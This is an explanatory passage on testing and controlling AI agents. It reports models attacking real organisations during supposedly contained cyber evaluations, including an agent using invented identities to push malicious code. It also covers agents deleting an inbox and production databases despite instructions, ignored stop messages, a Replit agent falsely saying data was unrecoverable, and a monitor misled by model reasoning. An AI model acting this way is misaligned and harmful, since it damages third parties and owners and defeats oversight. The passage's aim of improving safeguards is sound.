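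Other fixes in the same release also make OpenClaw's reports more accurate. The software used to treat a saved credential it couldn't read as missing, so an owner might have looked for a new password when the problem was an unreadable file. It also no longer treats an unconfirmed operation as a success during repairs to Git, a system that stores versions of files.

Earlier in the year, the developers had often reduced warnings instead, as when they removed false failure warnings in June. Another code change, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, lets owners suppress tool warnings during scheduled background checks. OpenClaw's changelog also lists a fix for Telegram that drops the fallback warning when the agent has recovered and answered. These changes are compatible with the November release, but each new rule for hiding false warnings could also hide real ones.

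### How much detail users should get

The case for more detail is that people need to identify a problem before they can fix it. Nobody would have found the missing `python` command from "Something went wrong". The exact error also lets the user check the model's explanation, which matters if the model sometimes invents one.

This is a strong argument for giving the text to an owner, but it doesn't justify giving it to Marek. Even for owners, repetition can make extra detail useless. OpenClaw's June notes describe repeated warnings about expired login tokens that buried useful entries in the operator's logs. The developers kept the first warning and summarised the duplicates, so the owner could still diagnose the fault.

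The arguments for reporting less detail are that it protects privacy and prevents false alarms. An agent that reports every failed attempt will worry people about problems it has already solved. OpenClaw's February change to short summaries addresses much of this concern.

But a summary can be too vague even for a customer. If the agent tells Marek only that "an error occurred", he doesn't know whether it booked the delivery before the error. He might book again, or wait for a confirmation that isn't coming. He doesn't need to know the cause, but he does need to know what the agent did and didn't do. The agent should tell him that it hasn't confirmed Tuesday and that he shouldn't set off yet.

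The harness could enforce part of this split by sending the full text of each error to whoever can fix it. A model can often correct a wrong file name or a badly formed date, so it needs the full message. It can't pay Ruth's bill, so for a billing error the harness could send the full text to Ruth and give the model only "calendar unavailable, owner notified, do not confirm dates". The model then couldn't reveal that the card was declined, and withholding the full text wouldn't make it harder for the model to recover. Someone would have to sort each service's errors by who can fix them and choose a cautious default for unfamiliar ones.

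Sometimes the third party does need to know the cause. If the agent had sent Marek's bank details to another supplier, "I can't complete your request" would be true but badly inadequate, because he couldn't protect himself without knowing what had leaked. Ruth might prefer not to tell him, and an agent that reports only to its owner would leave that decision to her.

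## Test runs that reached real systems: rehearsal before an agent acts

Ruth could send her agent fifty invented customer questions and read the answers before she lets Tom write to it. The trial protects Tom only if the agent cannot reach him during it. In 2026, four AI companies disclosed that models had reached other organisations' computers during tests that were supposed to be contained.

### Tests with an open connection

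Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. A common test is a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model has to retrieve secret text from a made-up company's machine. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports six runs in which its model Claude got into the real systems of three organisations.

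Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and Claude did have internet access.

The worst-affected company shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs, Claude took credentials from it and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. In the remaining run, Claude compromised a company's web application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

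In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests by the same contractor, Irregular. Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026). In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving Meta's language model Muse Spark internet access. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites one unnamed person for the claim that the model also changed the other company's internal systems.

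According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google's model Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Google said Gemini stopped on its own each time, and that Google hadn't disclosed the incidents because they did no harm. Irregular called this "the same issue" that the other companies had already reported, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

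Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's staff normally check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real company, but in this case they missed a little-known domain. The instructions also gave the internal addresses of the simulated target, and nearly all runs stayed there. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular insists that this wasn't a "sandbox escape". That is fair, since the models didn't have to break through anything, but the distinction made no difference to the affected companies.

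### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on so that its agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

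In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. No agent tried to break into AISI's own systems. The sandbox protected AISI from the agents, as intended, but it did not protect people on the internet.

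AISI paused its riskiest tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was resuming most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Mythos 5 acted outside its task in about a fifth of its AISI runs, whereas Irregular reports fewer than one incident per 10,000 advanced simulations. The two rates aren't comparable, because AISI's task was very hard and, in some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. The AISI runs also weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

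### What the models took to be a rehearsal

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to Claude's false belief that everything it encountered was simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the original run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Opus 4.7, an older model, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on.

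Telling an agent that nothing is real can make a test more dangerous if the test can reach real systems, because the model can use that claim to justify whatever it does. Testers should confirm, without relying on the model, that the test is isolated, for instance by trying to reach an ordinary public website from the test machine before each run. Anthropic lists a careful check of all internet paths among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

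### Forms of rehearsal

Most owners will never run a simulated break-in, but they can choose among several ways to try out an agent:

| Form | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The tool lists the changes it would make, without making them | Wrong targets, wrong quantities | Whether the real action would work |
| Mock service | A stand-in program answers requests with prepared replies | Malformed requests, bad handling of errors | Replies that nobody prepared |
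| Sandbox | Real commands run on a walled-off machine | Actual changes to files and programs | Effects on outside services and people |
| Simulated tools | Another language model makes up the tools' replies | Behaviour in rare or dangerous situations | How the agent behaves when it thinks the situation is real |
| Draft-only mode | The agent writes messages but can't send them | The exact words and recipient | What the agent does once someone replies |
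| Preview with approval | The harness shows a real action and waits for a yes | The content of that action | Anything the person overlooks |

Suppose Ruth asks an agent to send reminders to everyone with a booking tomorrow. She has four bookings, but a dry run lists 43 recipients, so she sees the mistake at once. However, a dry run is reliable only if the tool's preview code matches the code that sends the reminders. If a programmer has changed one and forgotten to change the other, the list may be wrong.

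With a mock calendar, Ruth could see what the agent tells Marek after a billing error without cancelling her subscription. But she would have to think of that error first. If her mock returns a clear error code, she won't see what happens when the real service returns an empty list instead.

A sandbox suits work that stays on one machine, such as editing files. An agent that handles messages mostly affects things outside the machine, and an owner who lets messages through the sandbox also lets in whatever they contain. Willison quotes Matthew Green, who asks whether sandboxing can contain rogue agents and argues that separate personal agents connected through e-mail, Slack, WhatsApp or shared documents have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a malicious program that spreads itself between computers. Putting each agent in its own sandbox doesn't help much if they all read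 one another's messages.

Simulated networks also leave out features of real ones. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no real users and no security team to respond to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A real company might be harder to attack because its staff would react, or easier because it has old, neglected machines.

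### Simulated tools since ToolEmu

Building a mock of every service takes a long time. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), by Ruan and colleagues, introduced ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools instead. If the agent tries to transfer money, the model writes a plausible reply from the bank. The researchers assembled 144 test cases with 36 sets of tools. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen.

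The models in that study are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. Anthropic checks its models with an in-house tool of this type and has released a version of it called Petri. After the incidents, Anthropic used the in-house tool to recreate them with a simulated internet and tasks that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

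These percentages are probably more useful for ranking the models than for estimating how often they would do harm in ordinary use, since the tool actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that at least part of its surroundings was fake, so Anthropic can't tell how many of those actions it would have taken against real people. Better simulation may not solve this problem. The tests could also understate harm, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

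Anthropic's earlier tests of this kind had not revealed misalignment this severe. A simulation covers only the situations someone has thought to include, and Anthropic had never tried a break-in exercise that mixed real-looking and fake-looking evidence and had no permitted solution.

### Draft-only mode

Draft-only mode avoids the problem of realism because the messages concern real customers and a person sends them. Ruth reads the agent's draft reply to Tom, corrects the price and sends it.

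This is reliable only if the harness withholds both the sending tool and its password. If Ruth just writes "only make drafts" in the setup prompt, the agent can still send. It can also send if she removes the message tool but lets the agent run shell commands on a computer logged in to her e-mail.

Drafts also don't show how the agent handles a conversation by itself. Ruth might approve a hundred first replies without learning what the agent does when a customer argues.

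### Why a clean rehearsal does not bind the next run

A harness usually has the model choose each piece of text partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. A single run can therefore be misleading. In July, Anthropic cited its internal research model's decision to stop by itself as one reason for "cautious optimism". When Anthropic later replayed the run many times from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

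This also weakens Google's point that Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents. A model that stops only half the time would still stop in all three one time in eight.

The world can also change after a rehearsal. A company name that nobody owns in March may have a live website by May. Irregular now says that testers should recheck their scenarios before each run, because people are constantly registering new domains. For Ruth, a second customer called Tom might make an instruction that worked last week ambiguous.

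The agent may also follow a different plan from the one it followed in rehearsal. It chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so one unexpected result can lead it to take steps nobody has rehearsed. Anthropic's internal research model worked on its assigned target for more than 400 actions, until the target machine switched itself off, as it had been set to do after 24 hours. The model then looked for the machine on the internet. A rehearsal of a few hours would have ended without a problem. An agent may also behave differently on a larger task, as one owner found when an agent that had handled a small test inbox moved on to her real one.

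### How many clean runs are enough

If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of an agent's runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* rehearsals all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault in 1% of runs and 50 rehearsals, this is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so Ruth's fifty invented questions would probably miss it. If the agent then does 50 real tasks a day, the fault will appear about once every two days on average.

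| Fault rate | Chance that 50 rehearsals miss it | Clean runs needed to exclude it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 29,956 |

The last column gives the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* is below 5%, where *p* is the fault rate. Dividing three by *p* gives a quick approximation. If the true rate were 1% or more, 299 runs would all come out clean less than 5% of the time. A clean series of that length does not mean there is a 95% chance that the agent is safe, and an agent with a fault in one run per thousand could easily produce it.

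Irregular says companies typically run at least thousands of simulations before a release, often within two or three days. A set of 5,000 runs has a 61% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one run in 10,000. Irregular's incidents also tended to happen hundreds of turns into a run, so thousands of short tests might have missed them.

The calculation is optimistic for Ruth as well. If she asks the same question 300 times, she learns little about the other questions her customers will ask. If her agent keeps notes between runs, an early success may influence later runs, so the runs may not be independent. When OpenClaw or the model provider releases a new version, she can't assume her old count still applies.

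### Approving the exact message

No practical number of rehearsals can rule out rare faults, so an owner who wants more certainty has to check the agent's real actions. How much these checks help depends on what she approves.

If Ruth approves only the goal "remind tomorrow's customers", the model chooses the recipients, the wording and the number of messages. When she approves the exact payload instead, she sees each recipient, the complete text, any attachment and the sending time. The harness stores what she saw and compares it with what the agent later tries to send. If even one character has changed, the harness has to get her approval again before sending the new version.

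Writing limits into an agent's goal helps, but Anthropic's experiments suggest that such limits lose their effect as a run continues. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run with an added reminder to leave alone any system the task didn't name. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read. It stopped in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A check in the harness stays equally effective throughout a run.

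AISI found even less effect, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI's researchers edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 received to describe the target as a real person unconnected with the test, and the model attacked just as often. But in one of Anthropic's experiments, an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original attack every time. Anthropic had put its statement in the latest tool result, which may explain the difference, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

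Approving exact messages would have helped Matt Robb. He might well have approved the goal "sell my keyboard", but he would presumably have rejected "Yep I'm here!" if Muse had shown it to him while he was out. A stored copy of what the user saw and approved would also help settle arguments like the one over Gemini's text message.

An approval should expire, because a message can become false within hours. It also has to cover the content that matters, since someone could change a price list after Ruth approves a link to it.

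### Prompts that people stop reading

Robb would have had to approve every line of a conversation about a $15 keyboard, and people who get many approval prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts.

That figure doesn't show how many people read the prompt, though it is often taken as a sign of careless clicking. If 93% of the requests were reasonable, a perfectly attentive user would approve 93% too. To measure inattention, a tester could insert some requests that any reader would refuse and count how many users approve them. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues measured attention more directly and found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen while installing an app. Installing a phone app in 2012 is a rather distant comparison, though people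 probably haven't become more patient since then.

Some designers respond by prompting for approval less often. The harness can let the agent read the calendar and edit files in a sandbox freely, and prompt only before something leaves the machine or can't be undone. It can also combine similar requests. Ruth would probably read one list of four reminders more carefully than four separate prompts, especially if a new recipient or an unusual attachment appeared at the top.

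Another reply is to have a second model do the routine checking. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier examines each proposed action that the user hasn't already allowed. If the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else. After three blocks in a row, the user gets a prompt. Anthropic later tested auto mode on three of its incidents and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like a normal exercise. Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar. Anthropic was testing its own product on three runs that were nothing like ordinary office work, so the results don't show how well auto mode would protect Tom.

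Anthropic has a separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An approval prompt that shows Ruth only the agent's own description, such as "send routine reminder", could mislead her in the same way.

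## An inbox deletion the owner could not stop from her phone

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent trashed or archived hundreds of Summer Yue's e-mails, although she had tried out the task for weeks and had told the agent to wait for her approval. She sent several messages from her phone to make it stop, but it continued until she reached the computer it was running on.

### Summer Yue's account

Yue is director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She first used OpenClaw on what she called a "toy" inbox of unimportant mail. According to Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, this gained her trust, and she then asked the agent over WhatsApp to check her real inbox too and "suggest what you would archive or delete". She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

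Willison describes the screenshots Yue posted of what followed. The agent ran shell commands containing notes to itself, including a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. At 6.00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The agent continued, with notes such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to her Mac mini and, as she told the agent afterwards, "killed all the processes on the host". Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes that exchange.

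Reports differ on how much mail was affected. The agent's apology mentions "hundreds" of e-mails, and *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa*, from the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset, reports over 200. According to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the "entire inbox". "Hundreds" is probably closer, though it comes from the agent's own account.

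The evidence for this incident comes from Yue's posts and screenshots. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, uses the word "reportedly" and cites only a Business Insider article. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it happened, partly because Yue never sent the word "stop" by itself. But people in a hurry often write more than one word, and OpenClaw's developers seem to have taken her account seriously.

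### OpenClaw's reply about the stop command

According to a reply to Yue on X, reproduced by PC Gamer, a plain "stop" would have aborted whatever the agent was doing. If several tasks were waiting, she would have had to send it several times. The harness recognised certain words as a command when they made up the whole message, and Yue's messages apparently didn't match any of them.

OpenClaw released version 2026.2.24 on 25 February, two days after Yue's post, according to its update feed. The release added "stop openclaw" and an exact match for "do not do that" to the stop phrases, and OpenClaw thanked Steinberger's account, among others, for the change in the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The harness now also accepts punctuation after a phrase, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!", and stop words in several other languages. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists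 all three phrases Yue sent. Verkkouutiset reports that Steinberger, whom OpenAI had hired that month, described adding safeguards as his most important task.

The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "Stop, those are my tax records" would presumably reach the model as ordinary text. This rule lets Ruth write "stop reminding Tom about his invoice" without halting everything else. But if the harness misses a real stop, she can lose hundreds of e-mails, whereas after an unnecessary halt she just has to start the run again. The harness could instead pause on any message that begins with "stop" and ask her whether she means the whole run.

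### How compaction can remove an instruction

Yue blamed *context compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and everything the agent reads, including e-mails, counts towards that limit. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary so that the run can continue. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a JPEG, which discards some detail.

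Suppose Ruth tells her agent, "Go through the unpaid invoices and write reminders, but don't send any until I've read them." After sixty invoices, the harness summarises the early part of the conversation as "Task: remind customers with unpaid invoices. 14 reminders written." The summary is accurate but omits the restriction, so a model that continues from it has no reason to wait for Ruth. The task easily ends up in a summary because it recurs at every step, while the restriction may have appeared only once, at the beginning.

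This would also explain why the trial on the toy inbox went well. Yue didn't publish her figures, but as an illustration, if a window holds 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and an average e-mail takes up 500, then 50 e-mails use an eighth of the space and about 400 fill it. An agent could handle the smaller inbox every day for weeks without compacting anything, so the trial would never have tested whether the instruction survived compaction.

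Yue wasn't certain that compaction was the full explanation. She had earlier deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and she wrote that she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The text of the summary could help settle this. Her explanation is probably right if the summary left out her condition, but if the condition was still there, the model acted against it.

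The agent's apology doesn't show whether Yue's instruction was in its input during the deletion. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the model could have given that answer either way.

Compaction also doesn't explain why Yue's later messages had no effect. They arrived while the agent was deleting, and the harness is unlikely to have summarised each one away within a minute. The agent started without permission, and Yue's inability to stop it was a separate problem.

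### A written limit and an enforced one

After the incident, the agent wrote a rule into `MEMORY.md`, a file of lasting notes, that it must show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. This is better than a rule in the chat because the file survives compaction, but it still works only if the model follows it. Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 showed that a written limit can lose much of its effect within a few turns even when it stays in the model's input. A larger context window, which some commenters suggested, only delays compaction.

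A harness can enforce the limit without relying on the model's memory. In a reader comment at Krebs on Security (2026), Josh Devon, whose team published an experimental extension for OpenClaw, contrasts a "polite request" with a policy that intercepts each tool call and denies the forbidden ones. He was promoting his own software, but the distinction is sound because a forbidden call fails even if the model forgets the rule, misreads it or never saw it.

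For Yue's task, the simplest enforced limit would have been a login that could read mail but not change it, which was all the agent needed to make suggestions. A rule in the harness needs more care, because the agent used the same command-line program, `gog`, to search the mailbox and to change it. If an owner puts the whole program on her list of permitted commands, the agent can delete mail as well as search it. The rule has to permit `gog gmail search` and block the commands that trash or archive.

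Enforced limits are also blunt, because a harness can easily check whether a command deletes something but not whether Ruth would miss the e-mail. Written instructions are still useful for that kind of judgement, as long as a mistake can't do much damage.

### Why a stop message can fail

If the harness doesn't recognise a message as a stop command, a setting determines what happens to it. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four modes. In `followup` and `collect`, the message waits until the current run ends, so an agent working through an entire inbox may finish before the model receives the message. In `steer`, the current default, the harness inserts the message into the run. In `interrupt`, any new message aborts the run.

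It isn't clear which mode Yue's agent used. The screenshots show no answer even to her first question, so her messages may have been waiting in a queue, or the model may have read them and carried on.

Steering can also be delayed. The harness lets running tools finish, then passes the new message to the model before the model's next decision. If the model has requested several tool calls in sequence, the harness can skip those it hasn't started, but it doesn't skip calls that run in parallel. The agent's note about looping suggests that a single call could also cause a long delay. If a shell command contains a loop that trashes 300 e-mails, the harness counts it as one tool call, so a message that arrives after the third e-mail is trashed doesn't reach the model until the loop has finished. Some work can't be steered at all. For example, when OpenClaw uses OpenAI's Codex as the runtime,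 it makes messages wait if they arrive during a compaction that the user started.

The model still has to interpret a message after receiving it. "Do not do that" is clear to someone watching the screen, but a model that has moved on to another command may fail to identify what "that" refers to.

In `interrupt` mode, Yue's question at 6.00 would have ended the run before she asked the agent to stop. An afterthought such as "include Friday's too" also aborts the job, but that seems acceptable for a task that deletes things. Replit's coding agent offers a similar choice between steering and queueing, also with steering as the default, according to Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*.

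A recognised stop phrase avoids most of these delays, but it may not stop everything the agent has started. OpenClaw runs subagents and scheduled jobs in separate queues, so stopping one conversation doesn't necessarily stop them. Programs the agent left running in the background need a separate command, and OpenClaw instructs users to "ask the agent to run" it, so the owner has to rely on the agent she is trying to stop.

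### Stopping the agent from outside the conversation

A stop control outside the conversation doesn't depend on how the harness or the model reads a message. It can still be faulty. The Openclaw Newsletter lists a proposed repair for a stop button in OpenClaw's web chat that got stuck. Each method also leaves something unfinished:

| Method | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised stop phrase | The conversation's current run | Background programs, scheduled jobs, requests already sent |
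| Ending OpenClaw's process | The harness and the runs inside it | Separate programs it started, requests already sent, and the task itself after a restart |
| Revoking the mailbox login | New requests to that mailbox | Work in the owner's other accounts, requests the mail service has accepted |

Yue ended the processes, which is drastic but needs no cooperation from the agent. In newer versions, this may not end the task, because eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026). That is useful after a software update, but not if the owner restarted the program to get rid of the task. An explicit stop is final, so the safest order is to send "stop" first and then end the process.

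Some actions that seem to stop the agent may not end its work. If Ruth closes the chat app, a run that the harness has accepted can continue without her. If she puts the computer to sleep, the work pauses, but OpenClaw can resume its queue when the computer wakes.

Ruth can revoke the agent's login from her phone, through her mail provider's account settings. This also blocks requests from subagents and scheduled jobs, as long as they use that login. But if the agent is halfway through a job, it loses the access it would need to clean up. It may also lose access to her calendar if it uses the same account for that. OpenClaw has a comparable control for people who share an agent. If the owner withdraws someone's access, the harness checks for this before each further action on that person's request, including actions by subagents.

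### What each second of delay costs

The number of items lost before a stop takes effect is roughly the deletion rate multiplied by the delay:

*items lost = items deleted per second × seconds until deletion ends*

Suppose an agent trashes one e-mail per second. "Lost" here means removed from the inbox, since an owner can often restore trashed mail. The delay starts when she notices the problem. The remote switch is a button on her phone that ends the process over a separate connection, and the last column assumes that the harness blocks further deletions after 20 until she approves more:

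| How the owner stops the agent | Delay | Lost without a cap | Lost with a cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat command that the harness recognises | 10 seconds | 10 | 10 |
| Remote switch | 45 seconds | 45 | 20 |
| Immediate walk to the machine | 2 minutes | 120 | 20 |
| Two minutes of failed messages, then the walk | 4 minutes | 240 | 20 |
| She is asleep and notices seven hours later | 7 hours | 25,200, or the whole inbox | 20 |

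The failed messages delayed the stop as much as the walk did. An owner who doesn't know whether her chat command works will probably try it two or three times before she gets up, as Yue did, so an unreliable stop control can be worse than none.

Large batches can also cancel out the benefit of a fast stop. If each command trashes 50 e-mails and the tool has to finish a batch once it has started, the recognised chat command could take up to 50 seconds longer to stop the deletion, and the number of e-mails lost could rise from 10 to 60.

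With the cap, the delay hardly matters, because the cap protects the owner even when she is asleep. She doesn't have to know a particular phrase to stop the agent. The cap also works if the model has lost its instructions, because the harness does the counting.

The harness has to count the e-mails themselves, across all commands, and refuse a batch that would exceed the cap before any of it runs. One of the agent's searches in Yue's screenshots had a maximum of 20 results, but a limit on each search doesn't limit the total if the agent keeps searching. A cap on tool calls would fail too, because a single shell command can delete hundreds of e-mails. The count also has to cover the whole job, because OpenClaw by default lets up to eight ordinary subagents per session work at once. If each had its own allowance of 20, they could delete 160 e-mails between them.

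A cap is a nuisance when the owner wants a big clean-up. With a limit of 20, clearing 2,000 old newsletters would take 100 approvals. She could instead approve one exact list of all 2,000, grouped by sender. The cap would then apply only to deletions she hasn't seen, though 20 of those can still include an e-mail she needed.

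## Deleted production databases: what can be undone and what cannot

A cap limits how much an agent can delete, but recovering deleted data depends on whether a copy survived and whether anyone knows where it is. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the production databases, which hold live rather than test data, of two small companies. Both owners at first had reason to think much of the data was permanently lost, but both recovered it.

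### Replit and the rollback that worked

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. The agent then deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and, by SaaStr's count, had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

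Those warnings were only text and did not restrict the agent's permissions. Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, so an agent working on a test version could run commands on the real records. SaaStr partly accepts the blame, since its team had never realized that the two versions shared a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a 20 July post reproduced by NDTV and wrote that it "should never be possible".

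The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his 18 July posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) says he recovered the data "manually", which presumably means he started the rollback himself.

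Replit's own documentation contradicted the agent. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes a passage from it saying that a rollback also reverts database changes. According to TechTarget, Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That explains why the agent lacked the right answer, but not why it was so certain in giving a wrong one.

The surviving copy was probably in the change history that Neon, which hosts Replit's databases, keeps for each database. Neon can restore a database to any moment in that history, which typically goes back up to seven days. If Lemkin got his data back this way, the agent's false claim was dangerous, because an owner who believed it for eight days might have found that the history had expired.

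Replit responded by giving apps separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that this change was already in beta that month. By default, the agent can now reach only the development database. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that they amounted to an enforceable code freeze.

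Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a later documentation page, describes a more limited rollback than the one The Stack quoted. It restores the files and the conversation, but restores the development database only if the user ticks a box. Users have to restore a production database separately, by choosing a point in time to return to. This is sensible, because a shop owner who undoes this morning's design change doesn't want to lose this morning's orders. But someone who clicks "rollback" after a deletion may see that the records are still missing and conclude that they no longer exist.

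### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS, founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment. The agent ran into mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

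To do this, the agent used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. A single request removed the production database. Crane says it took nine seconds, and Railway's software didn't ask anyone to confirm.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This statement, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did, as is the apology from Summer Yue's agent. The deletion request is much better evidence, and Railway has published the same request.

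The backups disappeared along with the volume, and Crane restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. Rental firms that had signed up within those three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe, whose records had not been rolled back, was still billing them.

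Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's post of 27 April announcing the recovery. Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has "all their data". He explains that the deletion made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but he doesn't say which copy Railway used. A backup several hours old would have missed the latest bookings, so if "all" is accurate, Railway must have had a very recent copy or the original disk.

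Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full access. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but the option wasn't obvious when they created one. Both seem partly right. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented this deletion. But those limits only control where a token works, and Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do. A token created to manage the production site's web address could presumably still have deleted the production data.

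Railway's main fix was to delay deletions. It already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours before erasing them, and it now applies the same delay to deletion requests sent by programs and to backups. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, and suggested having someone type the volume's name or sending the owner a text message. The text message is better because an agent could easily type the name. The delay helps even if the owner approves a deletion by mistake.

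Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough for him, but it would be too short for a business that closes at weekends. If an agent deleted the business's volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion would become final at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone came back to work.

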